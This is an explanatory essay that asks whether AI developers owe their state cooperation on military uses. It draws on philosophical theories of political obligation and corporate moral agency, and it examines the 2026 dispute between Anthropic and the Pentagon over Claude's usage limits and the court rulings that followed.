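# Do AI developers owe their state cooperation in military uses of their systems?

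## What it means to owe a state help with military AI

Armed forces now use AI to sort intelligence, plan operations and pick out targets. Private developers build most of the strongest systems, so a government that wants them has to turn to these companies and their engineers. Some developers sell the military whatever it wants. Others refuse, or sell only under usage restrictions, which are contract terms that forbid certain uses. Such restrictions were at the centre of the 2026 dispute between the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) and the AI company Anthropic. Critics of such refusals often argue that the company morally owes its country this help, some say as repayment for the public money that funded Silicon Valley's early research.

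The claim that AI developers owe their state help with military AI is hard to assess until we settle what "owe" means. A supplier can legally owe delivery under a contract. A citizen may morally owe the state obedience. Some people think citizens also owe it to their country to come forward when it needs them. An argument for one of these claims does not by itself support the others, though people who argue about military AI easily move from one to another.

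### Obeying the law and doing more than the law requires

A legal obligation is whatever the law in force requires of someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), many legal philosophers treat statements about legal obligation as plain descriptions of social fact. A tyrant's subjects have a legal obligation to pay their taxes, but it does not follow that evading them is wrong.

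Political obligation is a moral duty to obey the law of one's state because it is the law. Where the law demands what morality already demands, as with the ban on murder, this duty only adds a second reason to comply. It matters more where the law forbids something harmless or compels something that would otherwise be a free choice. In those cases, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, political obligation is the only source of a moral duty to comply. A legal order to adapt software for the army would be such a case for anyone who thinks that arming the state is neither morally required nor morally wrong.

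Civic duty is a supposed moral duty to do more for one's state than obey its laws. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh wanted the term "political obligation" to cover this too, including a positive duty to help secure the country's safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the two separate because "civic duty" already names what people appeal to when they urge others to vote, buy government bonds or give blood in a crisis. It leaves open whether anyone has such duties. A. John Simmons's *Political Obligation and Authority* blurs the distinction somewhat by defining political obligations as requirements to obey the laws and support the political institutions of one's own state. In his examples, though, support means not setting up rival versions of the state's central services and not resisting its lawful coercion, and a company can do both without selling the army anything.

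Philosophers normally ascribe four properties to political obligation. One is that it is pro tanto, meaning that it has real weight but that other reasons can outweigh it. They disagree about how much weight it has. M. B. E. Smith argued in 1973 that a driver who runs a stop sign with nobody around to endanger or influence does something too trivial to deserve blame, and that murder is no worse for being illegal. He concluded that the duty is "at most of trifling weight". Philosophers also disagree about how the duty works in a person's reasoning, though neither side treats it as absolute. H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz hold that a valid law excludes some considerations from the decision, so a developer under a legal order could not count, say, its own opinion that the money would be better spent on hospitals. Their opponents hold that the law is one heavy reason to be weighed with all the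 others.

The duty is also content-independent, meaning it holds because of who gave the order, whatever the order's merits. In Simmons's example, a person who refrains from theft because they promised their mother is not thereby honouring a political obligation. Similarly, if an engineer writes targeting code because she thinks the war is just, she is acting on that judgment, even if the law also requires her to write it. George Klosko rejects content-independence, and Laura Valentini argues that a duty based on consent can be content-independent but one based on fairness cannot.

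A political obligation is also general, covering all the laws and everyone who lives under them, though some laws burden some people more than others. A state may register only men for a military draft, and the duty to obey can still be general, so an order addressed to a single company is not an exception to it. Raz is the notable dissenter, since he thinks the law's authority varies from person to person and from law to law.

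The last property is particularity. A theory of political obligation has to explain why people owe obedience to their own state and not to any other equally good state. This matters in military service because, as Simmons points out, nobody can honestly accept an obligation to defend two countries against all enemies.

### Four ways a state can ask

A hypothetical firm, Larkfield, sells software that finds things such as lost hikers, leaking pipelines and stray cattle in aerial video. Its country's defence ministry wants the software to recognise targets for armed drones. The ministry can pursue this in several ways, and the firm's obligations depend on which one it chooses.

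The state may begin with an invitation, as when an official writes to ask whether Larkfield would bid for the drone work. No law requires a bid, so a refusal breaks no legal obligation, and it breaks no political obligation either, however weighty such obligations may be. Anyone who thinks the firm has done wrong must appeal to a civic duty to help defend the country, or to an ordinary moral duty such as rescuing people in danger. The civic duty would have to be unusually specific, because most civic duties leave people some choice about how to contribute. Larkfield could offer its search software to the army's medical corps and say that it had done its part. To argue that the firm must help with the drones, a critic needs the further premise that the country needs this particular help and cannot readily get it elsewhere. That premise concerns the merits of the drones, so the firm is entitled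 to argue about the merits too. A duty to obey would rule out that argument because it is content-independent, meaning that it applies whatever the merits of what is commanded.

Suppose instead that Larkfield is willing to sell, provided that a human being confirms each target. The ministry rejects the condition and demands a clause allowing "any lawful use". Larkfield does not set itself above the law by declining, as some people may claim, even though every use it objects to is legal. A law that permits a use does not oblige anyone to supply the tools for it, just as the law permits hunting without obliging anyone to sell rifles. There may be a good argument that private firms should leave such choices to elected governments, but that argument is about democratic authority, and the legality of the use does not settle it.

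Next the ministry penalises Larkfield by excluding it from defence work and telling its other contractors to stop using the software. (In the United States a supply-chain risk designation, which bars a supplier's products from some or all defence work, can have this effect.) The loss might ruin the firm, which is a strong prudential reason to give in but not yet a moral one. Robert Paul Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, distinguishes power, the ability to compel, from authority, the right to command. His example is a thief with a gun, who has power but no authority. A ministry that chooses its suppliers is not a thief, and its penalty may be legal, but the penalty is no evidence that refusing was wrong. The law may now require Larkfield to respect the exclusion, for instance by not selling through a front company, but it does not require the firm to agree to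 the ministry's terms.

Finally, the ministry can issue a legal order. The US Defense Production Act, for example, lets the government give its orders priority and direct private production for national defence. Suppose Larkfield's country has a similar statute and the ministry invokes it. If political obligation exists, Larkfield now has a duty to obey. But that duty attaches only to valid law, so if the statute does not cover rewriting software, the firm has no duty to follow the order, and it can ask a court to decide the question without being disloyal. The duty is also pro tanto, meaning that other moral reasons can outweigh it. Even a valid order might be outweighed, for example if the engineers knew that the software could not tell soldiers from farmers.

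A signed contract is legally binding, as a legal order is, so if Larkfield accepted the "any lawful use" clause last year, it is still legally obliged to perform even if its staff now have doubts. It has also made a promise, and many people who deny a general duty to obey the law still think promises carry moral weight of their own. But the promise covers only the contract's terms. If the ministry had signed a contract that included the human check and then tried to run the drones without one, the ministry would be in breach.

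### Where the duty might come from

Most defences of political obligation fall into four groups. Consent theories hold that people must obey the law because they have agreed to, either by oath or by some act that counts as agreement. Fair play theories hold that those who benefit from a cooperative scheme must bear a fair share of its burdens, and that citizens owe it to each other to do this by obeying the law. Membership theories treat the duty to obey as part of belonging to a political community, much as duties to parents are part of being someone's child. Natural duty theories hold that everyone, simply as a moral agent, must support just institutions, partly by obeying the laws of a just state.

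All of these are primarily theories of obedience. Someone could try to extend any of them into a theory of civic duty, but that would need a separate argument, because promising to obey the law does not include promising to volunteer.

*Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons 1999) distinguishes a state's justification from its legitimacy. To justify a kind of state is to show that it is morally acceptable and better than having no state. Legitimacy is a state's moral right to rule, which for Simmons includes a right to its subjects' obedience, and a state acquires that right over particular people through its actual dealings with them. Showing that a democracy is worth defending therefore leaves open whether it has any claim on Larkfield, although a very common argument about military AI concludes from this premise alone that the democracy's technology firms should help to defend it. Christopher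 Heath Wellman, who argues against anarchism and opposes Simmons in their book *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?*, agrees that benefiting people does not by itself justify coercing them. He notes that an investment company may not take control of someone's savings without permission merely because it would manage them well.

### The case that there is no such duty

Philosophical anarchists deny that citizens have any general moral duty to obey the law, even in a fairly just state. They claim that the mere fact that the law commands something is not a moral reason to do it. They generally do not want to abolish the state.

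Wolff argues that such a duty is close to impossible in principle. He defines authority as a right to be obeyed, and obeying as doing what someone says because that person says it. But people can reason about their choices, so he thinks they are always obliged to take responsibility for them, which means making the final decision themselves. An autonomous person may do what another person tells her to do, but never simply because she was told. On a sinking ship, for example, a passenger may follow the captain's orders about the lifeboats because confusion would lead to deaths, without acknowledging that he has a right to command. She would follow a fellow passenger for the same reason if the others had started to obey him. Since the state claims a right to command, Wolff concludes that its authority cannot be reconciled with autonomy, except in a direct democracy where every citizen approves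 every law. An engineer who accepted all this might still write the ministry's code during an invasion because she thought the defence needed it, and she would have done the same for a competent volunteer militia.

Wolff's argument has not persuaded many people, and even Simmons, the other leading anarchist, has called it a "failed attempt". John Horton finds it implausible that autonomy should override every other value, as the argument assumes, and Wolff himself grants that it can be reasonable to leave medical decisions to a doctor. Richard Dagger adds that people have to develop the capacity for autonomy, and that authority, including political authority, can help them do so. The most damaging objection is that if Wolff's principle rules out political authority, it seems to rule out promises and contracts as well, because a person who keeps a promise lets a past commitment settle what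 she does now. Larkfield could then abandon a signed agreement as freely as it could refuse an order, which few people on either side of the argument about military AI would accept.

Simmons allows that a state could have authority over its citizens, for example in an ideally free and just democracy founded on real agreement. He argues that existing states lack it because every attempt to show that they have it has failed. Few people have consented to be governed in a way that binds them. People receive most of a state's benefits, including national defence, whether they want them or not, so receiving these benefits does not amount to accepting them. Merely occupying the role of citizen cannot be enough, since citizens of the Third Reich had no duty to betray Jews in hiding. The duty to support just institutions is real, but it gives an American as much reason to support just Swedish institutions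 as American ones, so it does not satisfy particularity. Simmons doesn't think combining the theories helps either, because it yields only a list of reasons that sometimes favour obeying the law, and anarchists never denied that such reasons exist.

Even if no theory of political obligation works, it may not follow that there is no duty to obey. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have no agreed theory of morality in general either, yet few conclude that nothing is right or wrong. The anarchist replies that the four families of theory cover every possible source of a duty to obey. That reply depends on the list being complete, and it is weaker against someone who thinks one of the theories is merely unfinished. Horton objects on different grounds. He argues that people who gave up the idea of political obligation could not go on speaking of "our government" or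 "our state" in the ordinary way, so an anarchist who expects life to continue much as before has not thought the position through.

Thomas Senor, in *What If There Are No Political Obligations?*, attacks the same expectation. Simmons had said in 1979 that ordinary moral duties, above all the natural duty to support just governments, would largely fill the role of political obligation. Senor imagines Jane, an anarchist in a country much like the United States, who avoids every public benefit she reasonably can. The state jails her for refusing to pay tax. Senor argues that if she had no obligation to pay, the state had no right to demand the money, and jailing her was unjust. The state backs every law with similar threats, so a state whose citizens have no political obligations is unjust, and a duty to support just states gives nobody a reason to support it.

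This seems to prove too much. A state can stop a murderer without first establishing a right to his obedience, because the victim's rights are reason enough. Senor replies that on this view any vigilante would have as good a right to punish as the police. That is a real difficulty, but it concerns who may enforce morality and does not show that all enforcement is unjust. His argument does have force in cases like Jane's, where the state compels someone who is attacking nobody. An order forcing Larkfield to build a targeting system is much more like Jane's tax bill than like the arrest of a murderer. If the anarchists are right, compelled production is among the hardest things for a state to defend.

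### What is left if the anarchists are right

Even then, a developer would not be free to do as it liked. Simmons argues that people should not presume in favour of obedience and should decide case by case how to respond to the state, but that it can still be wrong to undermine the useful work of a decent one. Larkfield would have to ask whom the drones would protect, whom they would kill by mistake, and whether the ministry would otherwise buy something less accurate. It would also have to consider the plans others had made in reliance on it. If the firm had let the army build its air defences around the software, a sudden withdrawal could leave people exposed, which is a reason to continue even if no contract requires it. Senor doubts that frustrated plans weigh much, and observes that Edmund Gettier's short paper on the definition of knowledge upset many philosophers' plans without wronging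 any of them. That case differs from Larkfield's because nobody's safety depended on the old definition.

These reasons can favor either helping the state or refusing. If an invasion is under way and only Larkfield can supply a working system, they may require it to accept a mere invitation, which political obligation could never do. If the software would mostly kill bystanders, they may require Larkfield to refuse a valid order. They also apply regardless of borders. Wolff says that the anarchist has the same moral relation to her own government as to that of any country she visits, and an engineer who reasons this way might conclude that she should help a foreign democracy under attack before she helps her own.

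## What the US government asked of Anthropic, and what the law required

Larkfield is fictional, but its dealings with the ministry follow a real dispute fairly closely. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop the usage restrictions on its AI model, Claude. The Pentagon threatened to compel the company, then penalised it for refusing. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and neither side contests most of the facts in it.

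### The agreement and its two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through Anthropic's partner companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to build AI into the department's work. Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, which a Pentagon security agency granted after eighteen months of vetting.

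Usage restrictions were in force the whole time. The policy for Pentagon users was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. Once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, the company could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic would probably never have found out.

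In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services contain an "any lawful use" clause.

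Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits in a long email exchange with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. A supplier in any trade might say something similar about a product, and the objection would no longer apply if a later model were good enough. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The first of these arguments is about whether the law is adequate, so a promise to obey the law could hardly answer it. It is also easier to criticize than the second, since critics can ask why a company's opinion of the law should bind an elected government. Anthropic also objected on principle,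 saying that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

Michael objected that the terms restricted the Pentagon more than the law did, and that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He traced the second complaint to a meeting on 4 December 2025 where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to an officer in the middle of an operation it would look like asking a company for permission, so the Pentagon's dislike of it is understandable. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation while talking to a software vendor. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and the district court found no evidence that Anthropic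 had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

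The two threats rest on opposite descriptions of Anthropic, as a danger to national security and as essential to it. The district court took this as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a government can depend on a supplier it distrusts, as countries have depended on gas from unfriendly neighbours.

Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon wanted. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

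The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and said that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said "I think we are very close here", but they never reached a deal. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they stayed in force.

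Within hours of the break, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but that the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. For these limits, OpenAI relied on existing law and Pentagon policy, which the contract cited, and on safeguards it would run itself, including keeping the models in the cloud and involving its own security-cleared staff. A few days later it added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". The two companies professed similar limits and disagreed largely about their form. Anthropic insisted on limits that would hold even where the law allowed more, while OpenAI tied its limits mostly to rules that already bound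 the Pentagon.

### What the Defense Production Act could have compelled

Under the priority power in the Defense Production Act of 1950, a company must accept a defence order if it is capable of filling it. The Pentagon routinely uses this power to get parts and materials sooner. The president may also allocate materials, services and facilities as national defence requires. Wilfully disobeying is a crime that can carry a fine or up to a year in prison. The power to impose orders does not cover employment contracts, so an order could bind Anthropic but would not oblige any engineer to stay there and do the work.

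If computing capacity had run short, the government could almost certainly have used the Act to make Anthropic serve the Pentagon before other customers, on the terms already in force. It is less clear whether the government could have forced the company to sell without the two limits. The regulations that implement the Act let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term, since it had never supplied Claude to the Pentagon without those limits. The government could have replied that the phrase concerns matters such as price, and that otherwise any supplier could escape the Act by writing its objections into its standard contract.

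That reply has some force, because the Pentagon already had the model and lifting a purely contractual limit would have required no engineering. But Congress wrote the Act mainly to settle who gets scarce goods first, and it would be a stretch to use it to settle what a buyer may do with goods it already has. When Lawfare, a publication on national security law, discussed the threat, it said the Act would "potentially" have required Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

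An order to retrain Claude would have a weaker legal basis. Anthropic cannot update a finished model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, and the same regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could also have invoked the First Amendment, arguing that a developer's training choices are a kind of expression that the state may not dictate. No court has tested these arguments against such an order.

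As far as the court record shows, the government never issued an order under the Defense Production Act compelling Anthropic to hand over Claude. By 27 February, according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped that threat in favour of the designation and the ban. In August the district court described the Act as something Hegseth had proposed to apply. Anthropic sued over the president's directive, Hegseth's directive and the formal designations, and it would almost certainly have challenged such an order too.

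Unlike Anthropic, Apple received a legal order. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California told it to help the FBI get into an iPhone that one of the San Bernardino attackers had used. The FBI wanted Apple to write software that would switch off the phone's defences against repeated guesses at the passcode. The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. Apple asked the court to withdraw the order, arguing that the statute gave no such power and that forcing it to write code was compelled speech. In March the FBI dropped the case after an outside party unlocked the phone, so no higher court settled the question. Apple faced a heavier demand than Anthropic did, since it would have had to create something new, whereas Anthropic had only to sign different terms. Apple did not defy the law by resisting the order,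 since it took its objections to the court.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that foreign components could leave Pentagon networks open to attack. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the government had never publicly designated a company under it before. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under the 2018 Act has sixty days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in Washington and one before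 Rita Lin, a trial judge in San Francisco.

Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The district court read this as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at openly stated contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress and the Pentagon's own rules required. He had to explain why milder measures would not be enough, but he offered only boilerplate. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

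The assessment's substance did not hold up either. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model before delivering it. The same worry could apply to any software supplier, but the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and it offered no evidence that Anthropic had ever tried anything like this.

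Lin concluded that the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble, and the penalties came the day after Amodei's public statement. She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond. The government admitted that no statute supported Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company.

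By contrast, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its information systems posed a risk that the 2018 Act covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and wrecking an operation. That worry applies to a model trained to refuse requests, but less to the two limits in dispute, because they were contract terms and had no technical effect.

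The same three judges in Washington had signalled much of this earlier. On 8 April they refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes their ruling, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the supply of AI during an active military conflict. They were not sure of their ground, and the law firm Jones Walker notes that they said the case raised "novel and difficult questions". At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

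The two rulings are compatible in practice. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own information systems, even where a contractor would install it, but it may not forbid an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude for payroll. Civilian agencies may not cut Anthropic off on the basis of the president's ban. The rulings differ partly because the statutes are worded differently, and the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, might tamper with a system.

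The rulings are harder to reconcile on motive. Lin found retaliation, while the majority of the appeals court in Washington rejected the claim that the Pentagon had retaliated. The courts were looking at the same dispute and largely the same few days, so it seems most likely that they disagreed, with the appeals court deferring much more to the Pentagon. It is less likely, but possible, that both were right, because an official can have a sound reason to remove a supplier from sensitive systems and a vindictive reason to go after its other customers.

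Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. At the hearing, she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued in her dissent that Anthropic did fall within the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. Its summary is probably missing a "not", because that would be a strange reason to side with Anthropic.

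On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse bases this on the court's reversal of panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

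It is less clear whether the Pentagon still uses Claude. In early March its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a deadline that would have fallen around the start of September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company. But in the San Francisco case the government argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and in late August the district court referred to Anthropic tools "currently in use". The government's filing is better evidence than the Clearinghouse's report, so Claude was probably still running on some Pentagon systems at the end of the summer. The September ruling left the Pentagon free to finish removing it.

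Meanwhile, other parts of the national security establishment had moved closer to Anthropic. The court cited news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Anthropic also put substantial resources into securing critical software, at no cost to its national security customers. It was therefore helping its government, whatever the merits of its two limits.

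### Whether the government ever ordered Anthropic to supply Claude

The government came closest to an order on 27 February, when Hegseth stated in a post that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months. In a post the same day, Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Anthropic treated Hegseth's statement as a requirement, complaining in its emergency motion that the Pentagon was making the company supply Claude while forbidding other contractors to use it.

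The sentence calling for up to six more months of service while the Pentagon switched suppliers probably had no legal force of its own. The two supply chain statutes allow the Pentagon to exclude a supplier but not to conscript one, and Hegseth had not invoked the Defense Production Act. Anthropic's contracts obliged it to perform, but only on the existing terms, which included the restrictions. Even if the sentence was binding, it required nothing that Anthropic had refused, and Amodei had already offered to help with the switch. On 26 February, Anthropic had refused a new contract term that came with a deadline and a threat. On the record so far, the government never legally ordered Anthropic to supply Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, or to sell it without restrictions.

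Neither ruling contradicts that conclusion. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and that a vendor does not become an adversary when it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The D.C. Circuit decided that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier it considers risky, and a supplier can be risky without having broken any law. The consequences of declining may still be severe. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

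Some of the Pentagon's defenders also accept that a company may refuse to work with it. Former judges, former service secretaries and some employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs for Anthropic in Washington, while Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief for the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement criticising Lin's ruling, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". He objects to a vendor that works its way into critical military systems and then reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That is a serious point about what the Pentagon may demand of the suppliers it keeps, but it doesn't give any company a duty to become a supplier.

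If that is right, the duty to obey the law did not apply, and Anthropic's critics must appeal to some other duty. Hegseth seems to have had one in mind when he accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and promised the troops "a better and more patriotic service". Anthropic could have betrayed the country only if it already owed it loyalty. Since no contract or statute required the company to accept the new terms, that duty would have to be moral, and anyone who alleges it has to explain how a company, as distinct from the people who run it, could have such a duty.

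## Whether a company can have duties to a state

Hegseth accused Anthropic, not Amodei or the board, of betrayal. People who blame a company often mean only that someone in charge behaved badly. Taken literally, the accusation can be true only if there is corporate moral agency, meaning that a company itself, and not only its members, can have duties and be blamed.

The law's treatment of companies as persons does not settle whether they can have duties to a state. Werhane (2015), in *Corporate Moral Agency and the Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*, describes legal personhood as a convenience. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster killed eleven workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, nobody could trace everyone at fault at BP, the rig's owner and their subcontractors, so the authorities pursued the companies. This leaves open whether BP itself did wrong.

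### How a company decides

The philosopher Peter French gave the classic argument for corporate moral agency in 1979. He pointed out that every sizeable company has an internal decision structure. It has an organisation chart, which settles who decides what, and rules for recognising a decision as the company's own, including its basic policies. French imagined three Gulf Oil executives voting on whether the company should join a uranium cartel. They first read many reports, which so many people have worked on that any one writer's private motives hardly matter. If the executives follow the procedure and their decision to join fits company policy, their votes amount to Gulf joining the cartel for Gulf's reasons. Even if one of them voted yes only to please his boss, that is not Gulf's reason for joining.

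Anthropic's refusal fits this description well. Its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons had been company policy for two years, and they would have remained policy even if the staff who drafted them had left. French went further and concluded that companies are moral persons. Werhane thinks this goes too far, because people made every part of the structure and operate it. A company cannot act without them, and it takes moral considerations into account only if they raise them. But she rejects the view that a company is just a collection of individuals, since much of what it does cannot be divided among them. She calls companies "secondary" moral agents, and she would hold both BP and its managers responsible.

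### Three directors and two questions

Werhane's claim that some corporate decisions cannot be divided among individuals needs an argument, and Christian List and Philip Pettit give one in *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as anything that has goals, forms a view of how things are, and acts on that view to achieve its goals, whether or not it is conscious. But an agent's views must be reasonably consistent, and a group cannot ensure this by adopting the majority view on each question. Lawyers were the first to notice this problem, in courts where several judges must reach a verdict through separate findings. Pettit extended it to groups in general in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003).

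Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical maker of video search software, has three directors. They have agreed to supply the drone software if the military use is lawful and the system is reliable, and to refuse otherwise.

| | Is the use lawful? | Is the system reliable? | Should Larkfield supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tomas | Yes | No | No |
| Ines | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

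Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for supplying the software and still rejects supplying it. If the directors answered the first two questions by tossing coins, this contradiction would arise in six of the 64 equally likely combinations of answers, or about 9 percent of the time. For a very large board, the figure would approach 25 percent. Real directors share information and often think alike, so the contradiction is probably less common on real boards.

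The board now has to choose which votes count. If it counts the votes on the final question, Larkfield refuses, but the chair can give the ministry no reason that the board has not voted down. If it counts the votes on the two conditions, Larkfield has a coherent position and supplies the software, although two of the three directors think it should not. Suppose the board adds a third condition, that the work must not disrupt the mountain rescue service, and only Ruth thinks it would do so. Each condition still passes by two votes to one, so Larkfield would supply the software even though every director now thinks it should refuse.

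Better voting rules cannot entirely remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that if a procedure treats all members alike and settles every question by the same rule, it cannot guarantee complete and consistent group judgments for every combination of members' beliefs. To be consistent, a group must let its answers to some questions fix its answers to others, and it may then hold views that few or none of its members hold.

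This is good evidence that a company's position is more than a summary of opinions, but not that the company has a mind. The average of three guesses may be a number that nobody guessed, yet an average is not an agent. List and Pettit would answer that Larkfield, unlike an average, acts on its position and corrects it when it conflicts with its other positions. The puzzle also matters less where one person decides. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit allows a group to act through an authorised spokesperson as well as through a "constructed voice", such as a voting procedure. If a dominant founder speaks for an AI company and everyone else goes along, the company's view may simply be the founder's.

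### The sceptics

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that companies are not morally responsible for anything they do. In his view, people are responsible for an act when they intend it and carry it out with a body they directly control. A company has no such body, because it acts through employees who each decide whether to go along. If Larkfield's engineers write targeting code, he would hold that they share responsibility for it with the managers who assigned the task. Velasquez also objected that punishing a company hurts shareholders and staff who may have done nothing wrong.

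David Rönnegard's *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015) argues that a moral agent must be able to form intentions and choose freely among them, and that a company can do neither. A company's supposed intentions are either its members' intentions or a figure of speech. Rönnegard sees a company as a legal instrument that the state created to serve public and private ends, so citizens who want companies to behave differently should mainly press for new laws. On this view, a country that wants developers to supply its army should pass a law, because it makes little sense to blame a company for disloyalty.

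Defenders of corporate duties have a good reply to the point about bodies. A general who orders a bombardment is responsible for it without touching a gun, even though each gunner had to decide to fire. Velasquez could answer that the general at least formed the intention himself. The dispute then depends on whether a company's intentions are real. For List and Pettit, an intention is whatever plays the right part in guiding action, so a board's settled plan counts as one. Someone who thinks that only a being capable of guilt can have duties will not be persuaded.

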